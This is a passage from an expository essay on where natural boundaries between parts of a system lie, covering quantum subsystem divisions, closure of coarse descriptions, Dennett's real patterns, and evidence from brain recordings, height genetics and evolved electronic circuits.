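According to Zanardi and colleagues, neither division is correct in itself. A laboratory that can control each qubit separately has good reason to treat the qubits as the parts. But in some proposed computers that store information in the spins of electrons, controlling the interaction between two electrons is easier than controlling either spin alone, so agreement and sign may be equally good parts. They also described systems in which an experimenter could switch between divisions by turning interactions on and off.

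One criterion sets three conditions for a set of parts. An experimenter must be able to control each part, the operations on one part must leave the others unaffected, and all the operations together must generate everything that can be done to the system. *Geometric Quantum Computation* (2025) uses the same criterion, under which a division is more than a formal relabelling when the laboratory can operate on each part independently.

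This is a precise version of the argument about the heat pump and the boiler, but it has a limit that also matters for a planner. Zanardi and colleagues noted that a division can satisfy their conditions and still be impractical to use. For example, one could divide the energy levels of a highly excited atom into imaginary qubits, but computing with them would require exponentially growing amounts of some resource, such as the precision needed to tell the levels apart. A division that can be used in principle is therefore not necessarily useful, just as being able to detect the heat from room B doesn't make it a cheap way to warm room A.

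### Whether the dynamics pick out the parts

On the operational view, the parts depend on the experimenter. Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, asked whether the system's own dynamics could determine them instead. In quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian, which represents the system's energy, determines how its states change over time. Without a preferred choice of variables, Hamiltonians differ only in their spectrum, the list of energy levels, which corresponds to the list of decay rates in the building.

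Cotler and colleagues looked for ways to divide a quantum system into parts so that each interaction involves only a few of them. Most Hamiltonians have no exact division of this kind. For example, ten qubits have 1,024 energy levels, but a Hamiltonian with only pairwise interactions has at most 436 adjustable numbers, too few to match an arbitrary list of levels.

Cotler and colleagues argued that when such a division exists, it is almost always unique, apart from differences that they regarded as mere relabelling. They proved this for any class of systems in which at least one has a unique division. They found such an example numerically for chains of ten identical qubits that interact with their neighbours, and they expected the result to hold for other sizes and classes.

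There are exceptions, called dualities. In the Ising model, a chain of tiny magnets, each magnet interacts with its neighbours and with an outside field. One can instead describe the chain with variables that record whether neighbouring magnets point the same way. The equations then take almost the same form, with interactions only between neighbours, but the field and the interaction swap roles. Each new variable depends on several old ones, and some depend on a long stretch of the chain. Neither description has simpler interactions than the other.

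Cotler and colleagues also gave an example from classical physics. Four particles on a line that interact only on contact behave the same way as two particles on a plane that can interact at a distance. A preference for contact interactions would favour the four-particle description.

This result is quantum theory's best support for the view that the divisions exist in the world itself, but it concerns how many parts each interaction involves, not how weak the interactions are. Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio (2025), in *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory*, pointed out that gravity between masses passes the test because it acts between pairs, although its range is infinite. A system whose parts all affect one another strongly could pass without being nearly decomposable.

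Cotler and colleagues suggested that divisions that only approximately meet their condition might also be rare. But Soulas and colleagues cite a later result that most Hamiltonians have a division in which the interactions are approximately limited to pairs. If so, an observer who tolerates some approximation will usually find a division, though exact ones are rare.

Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, proved that no method can obtain a unique division into subsystems from the Hamiltonian's spectrum alone. For ten qubits, the transformations that leave the Hamiltonian unchanged have at least 1,024 independent parameters, while those that leave a given division unchanged have only 31. Most transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian therefore turn one division into another that fits the Hamiltonian equally well.

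The passage of time is one such transformation, and it shows why the different divisions can't all count as the same division. If the Hamiltonian alone fixed the parts, the passage of time would leave them unchanged. Stoica showed that parts that started out unentangled would then never become entangled, but in real systems they do.

Soulas and colleagues tried to reconcile Cotler's result with Stoica's. They argued that many readers had misunderstood Cotler's theorem, which selects a family of divisions that all stand in the same relation to the Hamiltonian. Stoica counts the members of this family as different divisions, while Cotler counts them as one. Soulas and colleagues thought Cotler's way of counting suits the foundations of physics better. They also claimed that the Hamiltonian and the system's current state together can single out one division.

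Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, rejected that claim. The construction also needs a list of how entangled each part should be for every possible state. He compared this to writing the electron's mass into a theory by hand and then claiming that it had emerged from the theory. If the list stays fixed while the system changes, the entanglement can never change, so someone has to adjust the list from moment to moment or tie it to one special moment.

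They do agree that Cotler's theorem can fix the form of the interactions, such as a chain of parts that each affect their neighbours, but not which measurements belong to which part. According to *To be or not to be, but where?* (2024), physicists usually supply that information beforehand by giving each location its own factor of the state space. They justify this by causality, since an action in one region should not immediately affect a separate one. Appealing to space and causality defends ordinary boundaries better than appealing to human instruments, because other agents in the same world would face the same limits. But it takes the locations as given and does not derive them from the dynamics.

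Others have looked for different criteria. *Wave packets from the spectrum* (2026) argues that the choice of division should depend on the system's current state as well as its Hamiltonian, because entanglement depends on the state. *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds* (Adil, Rudolph and colleagues, 2024) keeps the Hamiltonian fixed and searches for divisions, possibly several, whose parts behave almost classically. *Causality from the spectrum* (Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to the order of causes and effects.

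A division determined by a system's dynamics can also be fragile. The method in *Mereological Quantum Phase Transitions* (2025) selects the division with the least information leakage between its parts. At certain points, a small change in the Hamiltonian greatly changes which division the method selects.

The two-room building has such a point. If the exchange rate across the wall were 0.99 instead of 0.01, the rooms would still be the better division, but barely. At 1.01, cubicle A1 would exchange heat faster with B1 than with A2, and the better division would pair the cubicles across the wall. Near that point, two observers whose measurements differed by 2% could draw the boundary in different places. With the original wall, a measurement would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred to move the boundary.

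## When a finer description predicts nothing more

The room averages in the two-room building have closure, but weak coupling between parts does not guarantee it. An exact definition of closure shows why.

Let X be the detailed state of a system and Y a coarse description of it, so that anyone who knows X can work out Y. The coarse description is closed if

I(Y next; X now | Y now) = 0.

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much knowing X improves the prediction of the next Y, on average, for someone who already knows the present Y. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the quantity is zero, X may still contain much information about the system, but none of it improves this prediction.

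### Two systems with the same leak

Suppose a system has four states. States 1 and 2 form block P, and states 3 and 4 form block Q. At each step the system either stays in its block or crosses to the other one, and then lands on either state of that block with equal probability. Someone who knows only the block therefore always has to treat its two states as equally likely. The table compares four versions:

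| Chance of crossing from states 1 and 3 | Chance of crossing from states 2 and 4 | Average | Bits per step gained by knowing the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.61 |

If a crossing has probability *p*, the uncertainty about it is −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*) bits, which is 0.081 when *p* is 0.01. In the second row, someone who knows only the block has this much uncertainty. Someone who knows the state has no uncertainty half of the time and 0.141 bits the other half, or 0.071 on average. Knowing the state therefore reduces the average uncertainty by 0.010 bits per step.

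The systems in the first two rows have the same average leak, but the block description is closed only in the first. It is also closed in the third row, even though that system changes blocks in two steps out of five. Weak coupling and closure are therefore different properties, though weak coupling limits how badly closure can fail. If no state has a probability above a small ε of leaving its block, knowing the state adds at most slightly more than ε/2 bits per step to what the block already tells us about the next block.

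Someone who can also choose the state gains more than these figures suggest. Suppose the system is in block P and a planner wants to keep it there for 100 steps. In the first row, the system has a 63% probability of leaving during those steps, whatever the planner does inside the block. In the second row, the probability is also 63% if nobody interferes, but the planner can keep the system in P indefinitely by resetting it to state 1 before every step. Resetting it to state 2 instead raises the probability of leaving to 87%.

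An average can also hide a state that leaks far more than the rest. If each block has 100 states and only one of them ever crosses, but crosses every time, the average leak is again 0.01. Knowing the current state then removes all 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether a crossing will happen, and anyone who can set the state controls every crossing. This system isn't nearly decomposable, because that one state is coupled to the other block as strongly as states inside a block are to each other. An observer who measured only the total traffic between the blocks would wrongly conclude that the system was nearly decomposable.

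Simon's second proposition, that in the long run parts affect one another "in only an aggregate way", is weaker than closure. The original theorem, in Ando and Simon's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), represents a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each of them. For a system that moves at random, the theorem is about probabilities. Once the probabilities inside each block have settled, the chance of finding the system in a block depends only on the earlier chances for whole blocks. That also holds in the second row. But learning or setting the actual state puts the system back into the short run, when the details inside the block still matter.

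The accuracy of the aggregate approximation depends both on the strongest coupling between the parts and on properties of the parts themselves (Courtois, 1975, *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*).

### Software and hardware

When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on which electrons represent them. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) took this independence as their model for closed descriptions of natural systems.

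A system's possible histories can be grouped into causal states, where two histories share a state if they lead to the same predictions. The causal states and the transitions between them make up an ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts a process as well as its whole past allows. (This ε is unrelated to the bound on couplings.) A coarse process has its own ε-machine, which uses only coarse histories. Rosas and colleagues compared it with a second model, the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), which uses detailed histories but groups them by what they predict about the coarse future. The υ-machine therefore keeps every detail that helps predict the coarse future and drops the rest.

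| Kind of closure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Informational | Detailed histories add nothing to predictions of the coarse future |
| Causal | The ε-machine and the υ-machine of the coarse process have matching states |
| Computational | Merging states of the detailed ε-machine gives the coarse ε-machine |

Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. If the coarse description depends only on the present state, both imply computational closure, but computational closure does not imply either of them.

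The system with the uneven leak of 0 and 0.02 shows why. Its detailed ε-machine has four causal states, and merging them in pairs gives the two causal states of the block process, so the blocks are computationally closed. But the υ-machine needs all four states, because each leads to a different prediction about the next block. In a more extreme example from Rosas and colleagues, each block contains one state that always leads to block A and one that always leads to block B. The sequence of blocks can look exactly like fair coin tosses, although someone who knows the state can predict the next block with certainty.

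Another of their examples resembles Simon's picture of near-decomposability. A walker moves at random over a network whose nodes form communities, with strong links inside each community and weak links between them. The walker's current community predicts its next community as well as its exact node does. The proof relies on all the links between communities having the same strength, and all the links inside them having the same strength, so that the walker has the same chance of leaving a community from any of its nodes. The links between communities don't have to be weak. In a real network some nodes would have more outside links than others, and closure would fail however weak those links were.

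Closure can occur even without weakly coupled parts. One cellular automaton is a ring of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Each cell depends on its neighbours as much as on itself. Yet whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes, so it can be predicted perfectly from its current value alone.

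A closed description can also be useless. A constant is closed, and so is pure noise, because a finer description doesn't help predict it. Rosas and colleagues dealt with such cases by comparing the ε-machines of closed descriptions, which shows that constants and noise do no computation. Several closed descriptions at different levels may still remain. In the network, for example, the size of the walker's community is also closed, and it is coarser than the community itself. A system with five states has 52 possible coarse descriptions, and closure can rule out some of them and still leave more than one.

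*Emergence* (2025), a review of theories of emergence, says it is unclear how the three closures relate to novelty, another proposed mark of emergence. This is less of a problem for a theory of boundaries, since a boundary can be useful without being novel.

### Symmetry and noisy measurements

In the system with the even leak of 0.01, we could swap states 1 and 2 without changing any of the probabilities, which isn't true of the system with the uneven leak. Rosas (2025) proved in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* that when a system has symmetries like this, merging the states they interchange gives a closed description. A system with many symmetries has a hierarchy of closed descriptions, from fine to coarse.

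Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. For a system whose next step depends only on its present state, closure holds from every starting point if all the states in a block have the same total chance of moving to each other block, even if they lead to different states within those blocks.

A standard model of a gas has this property. The gas fills two connected chambers, and at each step at most one molecule, chosen at random, moves to the other chamber. The molecules are interchangeable, so the number in each chamber predicts its own future as well as a list of which chamber each molecule is in. Rosas calculated how much less computation an observer needs to estimate this number from noisy measurements than to estimate the full arrangement. With 40 molecules there are 2<sup>40</sup> possible arrangements, and a computer that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second would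 need about fourteen days to update its estimate of all of them once. With 50 molecules it would need about 40,000 years. Updating its estimate of the number in each chamber would take a few quadrillionths of a second.

This is a precise version of Simon's suggestion that structure in the world makes it comprehensible to limited minds. The observer's measurements must also have the same symmetry as the gas. A sensor that works better for some molecules than for others would break that symmetry.

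Even when the measurements meet this condition, tracking each molecule can help. Suppose there are two molecules, and noisy sensors first report one on the left and the other on the right. If the next report is the same, there is probably one molecule in each chamber. If it swaps them, at least one reading must be wrong, because only one molecule can move at a time. Someone who keeps only the totals can't tell these cases apart, because every report shows one molecule on each side. The extra detail helps to establish how many molecules are in each chamber now, though it doesn't help to predict how that number will change. A planner could therefore gain from a finer model even where closure is exact.

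### Records and experiments

An observer who records only the blocks can't tell the even leak of 0.01 from the uneven one, because both systems produce block sequences with the same statistics. Only someone who can see or set the state will notice the difference. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out more generally that closure under observation does not guarantee closure under intervention. A coarse rule can fit the historical frequencies well and still fail when the system starts from an unusual state.

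Whether the blocks are closed also depends on the detailed description used for comparison. They may be closed relative to the four states, but if each state contains finer ones that no instrument has yet distinguished, some of those may cross between blocks more often than others. Rosas and colleagues recognised that their causal conclusions hold only if X includes everything relevant, and that otherwise closure describes the best prediction the available data allow. They added that estimating ε-machines for large real systems is still difficult.

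In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures of whether a high-level explanation is valid. They simulated ten systems whose correct explanations are generally agreed, then altered either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched. Only causal measures that also tested the variables left out of the explanation reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. Measures based on observation or information theory did not. Their own measure, designed on this principle, passed every test and could settle on a value after as few as 30 sampled interventions. The systems were idealised and fully known, so finding the right interventions in an unfamiliar system would be much harder.

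These results suggest that a planner should test a boundary by intervening on the details that the usual description omits.

Exact closure is probably rare outside models, because even a slight difference between two merged states destroys it. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) therefore covers both strict and approximate closure. Approximate closure requires someone to decide how large a failure to accept, so the definition again depends on the observer's tolerance.

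### How much detail the data can support

Closure concerns which states a description can merge. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes this from a second kind of compression, in which a system's large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of its parameters, the numbers a model must specify. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), physicists used information theory to follow how a hierarchy develops in which a few parameter combinations matter much more than the rest. They found the same hierarchy in models from many other sciences, and concluded that it explains why large-scale theories work in physics and why models with many parameters can make good predictions in other fields.

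The two-room building has a hierarchy of this kind. Suppose the heater again warms cubicle A1 by 4 degrees. After *t* hours, A1 is still

1 + e<sup>−0.02*t*</sup> + e<sup>−2*t*</sup> + e<sup>−2.02*t*</sup>

degrees above its starting temperature. Someone measures A1 during the first hour with a thermometer whose readings have a random error of about 0.5 degrees. The last column of the table gives the number of readings they must average to make the error as small as the effect they are looking for:

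| Detail | Largest effect on A1 in the first hour (degrees) | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Heat passes through the partition to A2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Heat passes through the wall to room B | 0.022 | About 500 |
| The fast differences fade at two rates, 2 and 2.02, instead of one | 0.000013 | About 1.4 billion |

The building fixes the order in which these details appear, and the observer decides where to stop. The gaps are so large that many different observers will stop in the same place, and someone with 500 million readings would know no more of these details than someone with 500.

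The observer can change the order by measuring something else. Someone who knows how much heat went in and takes all the readings six hours later needs only about 20 to detect the wall's effect. By then the fast differences have almost vanished, and detecting them would take nearly two billion readings.

*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) describes a method that lets the amount of data determine how complicated the model should be. Before seeing the data, the modeller chooses the range of possible parameter values about which the data are expected to give the most information. For example, a single toss of a coin with an unknown bias can give at most one bit of information, and the best model for learning from it contains only two possible coins, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. With two tosses, the best model adds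 a fair coin and assigns it a probability of 2/17, and the maximum rises to about 1.09 bits. More tosses allow the model to distinguish more degrees of bias.

More tosses don't create new kinds of coin. The model describes which coins an observer could tell apart, so it is simple because data are scarce, whereas the order of details in the building comes from the strength of the couplings. A model of an economy or a cell may have few parts for either reason. More data would add parts to the model if the data were limiting it, but might add nothing useful if detecting the next detail would take a billion more readings.

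### Real patterns

Philosophers have also used prediction to explain how a coarse description can be objectively right. In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) wanted to defend talk of beliefs and desires, which nobody can find by examining single nerve cells. He compared them to patterns in data. His example is a picture of 900 dots in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, except where noise has changed some of them. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. By a standard formula, the exceptions take about 73 bits if noise has changed 1% of the dots, 420 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% they take all 900 bits, and no pattern is left.

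According to Geometry Matters, Dennett counts a pattern as real if such a shorter description exists, "whether or not anybody can devise it". According to the philosopher James McAllister, Dennett also used projectability to separate real patterns from spurious ones, meaning that a real pattern should continue to hold in new cases.

Causal states make part of this idea exact. Rosas and colleagues proved that any description that predicts the coarse future as well as possible must contain at least the distinctions in the υ-machine. So once someone has chosen what to predict, the system determines the smallest set of distinctions needed to predict it as well as possible. Before that proof, *Brainchildren*, a review in The Bactra Review of a book by Dennett, noted that nobody had shown that minimal models of this type are unique.

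One serious objection is that high-level models usually discard detail instead of compressing it. A model that tracks the number of gas molecules in each chamber is short because it leaves out their positions, which nobody could recover from it. But if a model may leave things out, almost any system can be made to fit almost any pattern. With a long enough list of correspondences, someone could interpret the changing shapes of a cloud as the moves of a chess game.

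*Really Real Patterns* (2022) replies with a different test, which measures how hard it is to interpret the physical system as an instance of the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program can do the interpreting. Counting molecules takes a short program, whereas interpreting clouds as a game of chess takes a list about as long as the game. A program's length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most the length of a translator between them. That hardly matters for a large pattern, though it could decide a close case. Dennett declined to say whether his position was a kind of realism, but this test makes the realist answer much easier to defend.

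James Ladyman and Don Ross extended the idea to all the sciences in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. They held that the things sciences describe are real patterns, which simplify our description of the world and would persist if conditions were somewhat different. What exists, in their account, is relative to scale, so a pattern that one science treats as an individual thing may not be one at another science's resolution. Ladyman and Lorenzetti give the example of a wave approaching the shore, which is a real pattern because people can base predictions and explanations on it. The water molecules mostly stay behind as it passes, so someone who followed only a few of them would find nothing that travels with the wave. Ross had called this view "rainforest realism", and it has much in common with Wimsatt's defence of a crowded world.

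*Structural Realism and Effective Ontology* argues that scale-relative patterns belong to the "modal structure" of the world, the facts about what would happen under various conditions. It is responding to the objection that observers choose the scale, so if what exists depends on scale, it seems to depend on observers too. On that view, a planner that worked only with molecules would live in a world without waves. But at the scale of a beach, a wave's position and speed predict when the sand will get wet, and this is true whichever scale anyone uses. A planner that followed every molecule could work out the wave from the molecules and confirm the prediction.

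This is a good defence of the wave, but it does not show that a planner needs only the wave. The blocks with the uneven leak of 0 and 0.02 also pass both tests, since the present block predicts the next one compactly and reliably. They are real patterns, but someone who can set the state inside them can stop every crossing.

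## What finer measurement and automated search found at supposed boundaries

Those blocks are an invented example. To learn whether real boundaries hide such interactions, we need cases where someone examined a boundary more closely than before. Neuroscientists and geneticists have done this by collecting far more data, and engineers by letting automated searches connect components in ways designers normally avoid.

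### Brain responses outside the expected areas

Neuroscientists link many functions to particular parts of the brain, such as vision to the occipital lobe. Much of their evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen near active nerve cells. These changes are small compared with the noise, so researchers usually count an area as active only if its signal passes a statistical threshold. An area below the threshold may not respond at all, or it may respond too weakly for the data to reveal.

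In 2012 Javier Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues averaged many repetitions of a simple task and found responses far beyond the usual brain areas. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* (2023) describes a similar experiment with several tasks. Each task followed a one-minute cycle, so the signal in any area that responded should have risen and fallen once a minute. Nearly all areas did this in every task, including some that nobody expected to be involved. So did the white matter, the nerve fibres that connect areas. The one-minute rhythm was absent when participants rested, so the scanner alone probably did not produce it.

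The usual areas, such as the occipital lobe in visual tasks, still responded most strongly. A map of the strongest responses would look much as it did before, while a map of all detectable responses would cover almost the whole brain. Most of the activity still occurs within the old boundary, but some occurs outside it.

Blood oxygen is also an indirect measure of neural activity. A task can make people more alert or change their breathing, which could affect the blood supply to brain areas that play no part in the task. Comparing the task with rest does not rule this out.

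Better analysis can also make a widespread response disappear. *The NIRS Analysis Package* reports a test of near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. When one participant did a visual task, a first analysis found activity in 46 of 52 channels. But successive readings in such data tend to resemble one another, and treating them as more independent than they are overstates the evidence. After the researchers corrected for this, only channels over the visual areas remained active, both in this participant and in a group of twelve. Most of the apparent spread in the first analysis was noise, though smaller responses elsewhere could still have fallen below the threshold.

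### Recordings from single neurons

The International Brain Laboratory avoided the problems of blood-oxygen measurements by recording the electrical activity of neurons. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports these recordings, which came from 139 mice that 12 laboratories had trained on the same task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. Mice received water for a correct turn and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one. They were right about 81% of the time.

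Earlier studies had typically recorded from areas that researchers already expected to matter, but the 12 laboratories inserted their probes on a regular grid. They made 699 insertions in 279 areas and picked up 621,733 signals, each from one neuron or a few close together. Strict quality checks left 75,708 that clearly came from single neurons, and the main analysis used 62,857 of these, from 201 areas.

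| What the mice saw or did | Period analysed | How widely neurons reflected it |
|---|---|---|
| Side on which the image appeared | 100 milliseconds after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons |
| Direction the mouse chose | 100 milliseconds before the wheel first moved | 4% of neurons |
| Reward or error signal | 200 milliseconds after it began | Nearly all areas |
| Speed of the wheel | From 200 milliseconds before the wheel first moved to 1,000 after | 163 of 201 areas |

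The table exaggerates the contrast, because the first two rows count neurons and the last two count areas. An area counts if a program can predict the event from all its neurons together, which may be possible even when only a few of them respond. But the contrast is real, since the researchers could predict the image's side from fewer areas than they needed to predict the mouse's choice. Even in the visual cortex, at most about 10% of neurons responded to the image's side, perhaps because many of them respond to other parts of the visual field.

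How far the visual response appeared to spread depended on the method. A program could work out the image's side from activity in many areas, but the image and the mouse's choice usually went together, so activity in some of these areas may have reflected only the choice. When the team compared trials that differed only in the image, fewer areas showed a difference. With another method, which pooled neurons from all the sessions, the team found a difference in 104 areas.

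How well the classical boundary around vision held also depended on time. The signal reached the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds, and the primary visual cortex after about 42. Parts of the midbrain and hindbrain responded only after 100 to 120 milliseconds. The boundary therefore describes the first tenth of a second well and later moments less well, much as the rooms of the two-room building count as separate only for a while.

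The most widespread signals are the hardest to interpret. The water reward made the mice lick, and activity in many areas rose and fell in step with the licking, about ten times a second, so what looks like a response to reward may be a response to movement. In most areas, the activity of more than half of the neurons correlated with movements of the nose, paw, pupil or tongue.

The team also asked whether past activity in one area helped predict activity in another. They found strong predictive links between pairs of areas in all major parts of the brain, and the strength of a link depended only weakly on distance. This fits Simon's point that nerve cells let distant things interact strongly, although one area can help predict another without affecting it, for example if a third area drives both.

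Activity in many brain areas could therefore be used to predict what a mouse is about to do, but there may be far fewer areas where intervening would change what it does. Meshulam and colleagues noted that silencing areas involved in decisions has sometimes had little effect on behaviour. An area can reflect a choice because it helps make it or because it receives a copy of a command from elsewhere. The team concluded that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour, but could not determine whether the different systems make specific contributions. Only experiments that change the activity could settle that.

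Newer probes can record such signals from more neurons at once. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, recorded from 3,072 channels simultaneously while mice performed complex sequences of licks, and decoded the movements from activity in more than 20 regions. As in the earlier findings, the signal was widespread and accompanied movement.

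### Thousands of small effects on height

If finer measurement keeps finding weaker effects, it might eventually find them everywhere. Genetics allows a clear test, because the genome has a known length and researchers can calculate how much of it they have linked to such effects.

To find genetic influences on height, researchers compare many people at more than a million positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each position, they test whether people with one version are taller on average than people with the other. Because they run so many tests, they accept a result only if chance would produce it less than five times in 100 million. At that threshold, 1.4 million tests would produce about 0.07 false results on average.

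*Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* reports that three early studies, with more than 50,000 people between them, found 54 places in the genome that together explained only about 5% of the variation in height. According to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, a 2010 study of more than 180,000 people raised this to 180 places and about 10%. Yet comparisons of twins suggest that genes account for around 80% of the variation. Most of the genetic influence was either too weak to detect or in places the studies did not cover.

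*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies covering about 5.4 million people.

| People studied | What the researchers found | Share of the variation in height it explained |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 | 54 places | About 5% |
| More than 180,000 | 180 places | About 10% |
| 5.4 million | 12,111 variants in 7,209 segments | 40% in people of European ancestry |

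The larger sample can reveal smaller effects, much as averaging more thermometer readings gives a more precise temperature. If both versions of a variant are equally common and height has a standard deviation of 6.5 centimetres, a standard formula gives a study of 50,000 people about an even chance of detecting the variant when each copy changes height by about 2.2 millimetres. With 5 million people, a study would have the same chance of detecting a change of about 0.22 millimetres per copy.

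The 7,209 segments that Yengo and colleagues found average about 90,000 letters of DNA and cover about 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, they contained around 100% of the influence that common variants have on height. The other 79% of the genome added almost nothing, even though the study could detect effects of a fraction of a millimetre. This result goes against some researchers' earlier proposal that studies like this one would eventually implicate effectively every gene and region.

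The team checked whether any large set of segments would have accounted for as much of the influence. They randomly chose variants that matched the real ones in how common they were and in how strongly people inherit them together with their neighbours. The segments around these variants accounted for only about 27% of the influence, the same as their share of all the variants tested. The real segments were also no richer than the rest of the genome in variants that affect body-mass index, a trait with little genetic overlap with height. So the boundary around the 21% is specific to height and would probably move for another trait.

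The variants also cluster. About 69% had another independent variant within 100,000 DNA letters, and 25 lay close together near *ACAN*, a gene whose mutations cause short stature. Other clusters tended to lie near genes whose mutations cause skeletal growth disorders. In a separate sample of 49,160 people from Estonia, the variants' estimated effects correlated at 0.93 with those in the original study.

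The figure of 21% depends partly on how Yengo and colleagues drew the segments. They took 35,000 letters on each side of a variant, the smallest distance at which the segments held nearly all the influence. The study covered only common variants, and rarer ones may lie outside these segments. It also measured the effects of variants on a trait and did not test whether genes affect one another, so it is only indirect evidence about near-decomposability.

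It does show clearly that individually negligible effects can add up to a large one. The 12,111 variants each explain about 0.003% of the variation on average, but together they explain 40%, and rounding each one to zero would discard all of it. Simon's ε has the same weakness because it limits the strength of each coupling between two parts but not the sum of the couplings, so a part with thousands of weak connections can depend heavily on the rest of the system.

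These effects can still be hard to use once they are detected. A variant near the limit of detection would change a person's height by about the thickness of two sheets of paper. The study also usually identifies a stretch of DNA rather than the letter responsible, because people inherit neighbouring letters together and a variant with no effect can mark an influential one nearby. Even someone able to edit genes would often not know which letter to change.

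Markers also carry over imperfectly from one population to another. The 12,111 variants that explain 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry explain only about 10% to 20% in other groups. The segments and the sizes of the effects were similar in all the groups, so Yengo and colleagues thought the main reasons for the drop were differences in how common the variants are and in how closely the markers are correlated with the causal variants.

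As in the two-room building, the broad outline appeared before the details. Yengo and colleagues found that identifying the relevant biological pathways took smaller samples than finding particular genes and variants.

### Circuits that used the physics of the chip

Electronic engineers build nearly decomposable systems on purpose. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, described their usual method when he introduced a circuit designed by simulated evolution. They break a system into parts small enough to understand, restrict how the parts interact so that the interactions are understandable too, and then do the same at higher levels. In a digital circuit, for example, designers treat each part's output as a 0 or a 1, although the transistors inside it can produce any voltage in between.

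Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, removed these restrictions. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a computer can rewire, and limited the search to a corner of 10 by 10 cells. A program generated 50 random sets of wiring instructions, loaded each onto the real chip, and measured how well the chip could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. The best designs had the most offspring, which the program altered at random and tested again. The search ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks.

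The task was hard because a signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while each cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times as long, and the chip had no clock or outside components to measure such long intervals. Thompson wrote that many people thought it would not be possible.

His earlier experiments had failed because the program recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1. He succeeded once the program measured the average voltage and could reward small improvements. The chip had not changed, but rounding its output had hidden the steps that led to a solution.

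By about generation 4,100 the circuit appeared to work perfectly. Its wiring had many feedback loops and no modules, like the simulated networks that evolved without a penalty on connections. Thompson then looked for the cells it needed by fixing their outputs one at a time and checking whether performance suffered. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, and some of those had no wired path to the output, yet fixing one of them made the circuit work much worse. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

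A few cells in one corner had effects too small for the automatic test to detect, but performance dropped noticeably when Thompson fixed all of them at once. As with height, he would have underestimated the total if he had tested each influence separately and treated the small ones as zero.

Thompson thought a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task, though he admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". The circuit depended on the conditions in which it evolved. When he loaded the best design onto another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the same population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. The circuit worked flawlessly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but at 23.5 °C and 43 °C its output occasionally switched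 when it should have stayed steady. He planned to evolve later circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, hoping that only robust solutions would survive.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Paul Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing, but Layzell gave the search only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. In 10 of 20 runs, the search produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

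Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. Layzell had to reward strong output even if it was only noise, because ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. These circuits produced strong output by amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The circuit board's copper tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch let the circuit pick up very faint signals. The circuit was so sensitive that its output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near it.

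No one had thought of the computers as part of the circuit. Wimsatt expected researchers to miss interactions with the surroundings in this way. But the radio failed as an oscillator, which was what Layzell wanted. The search used the coupling because of a flaw in the score, and the coupling did not help with the intended task.

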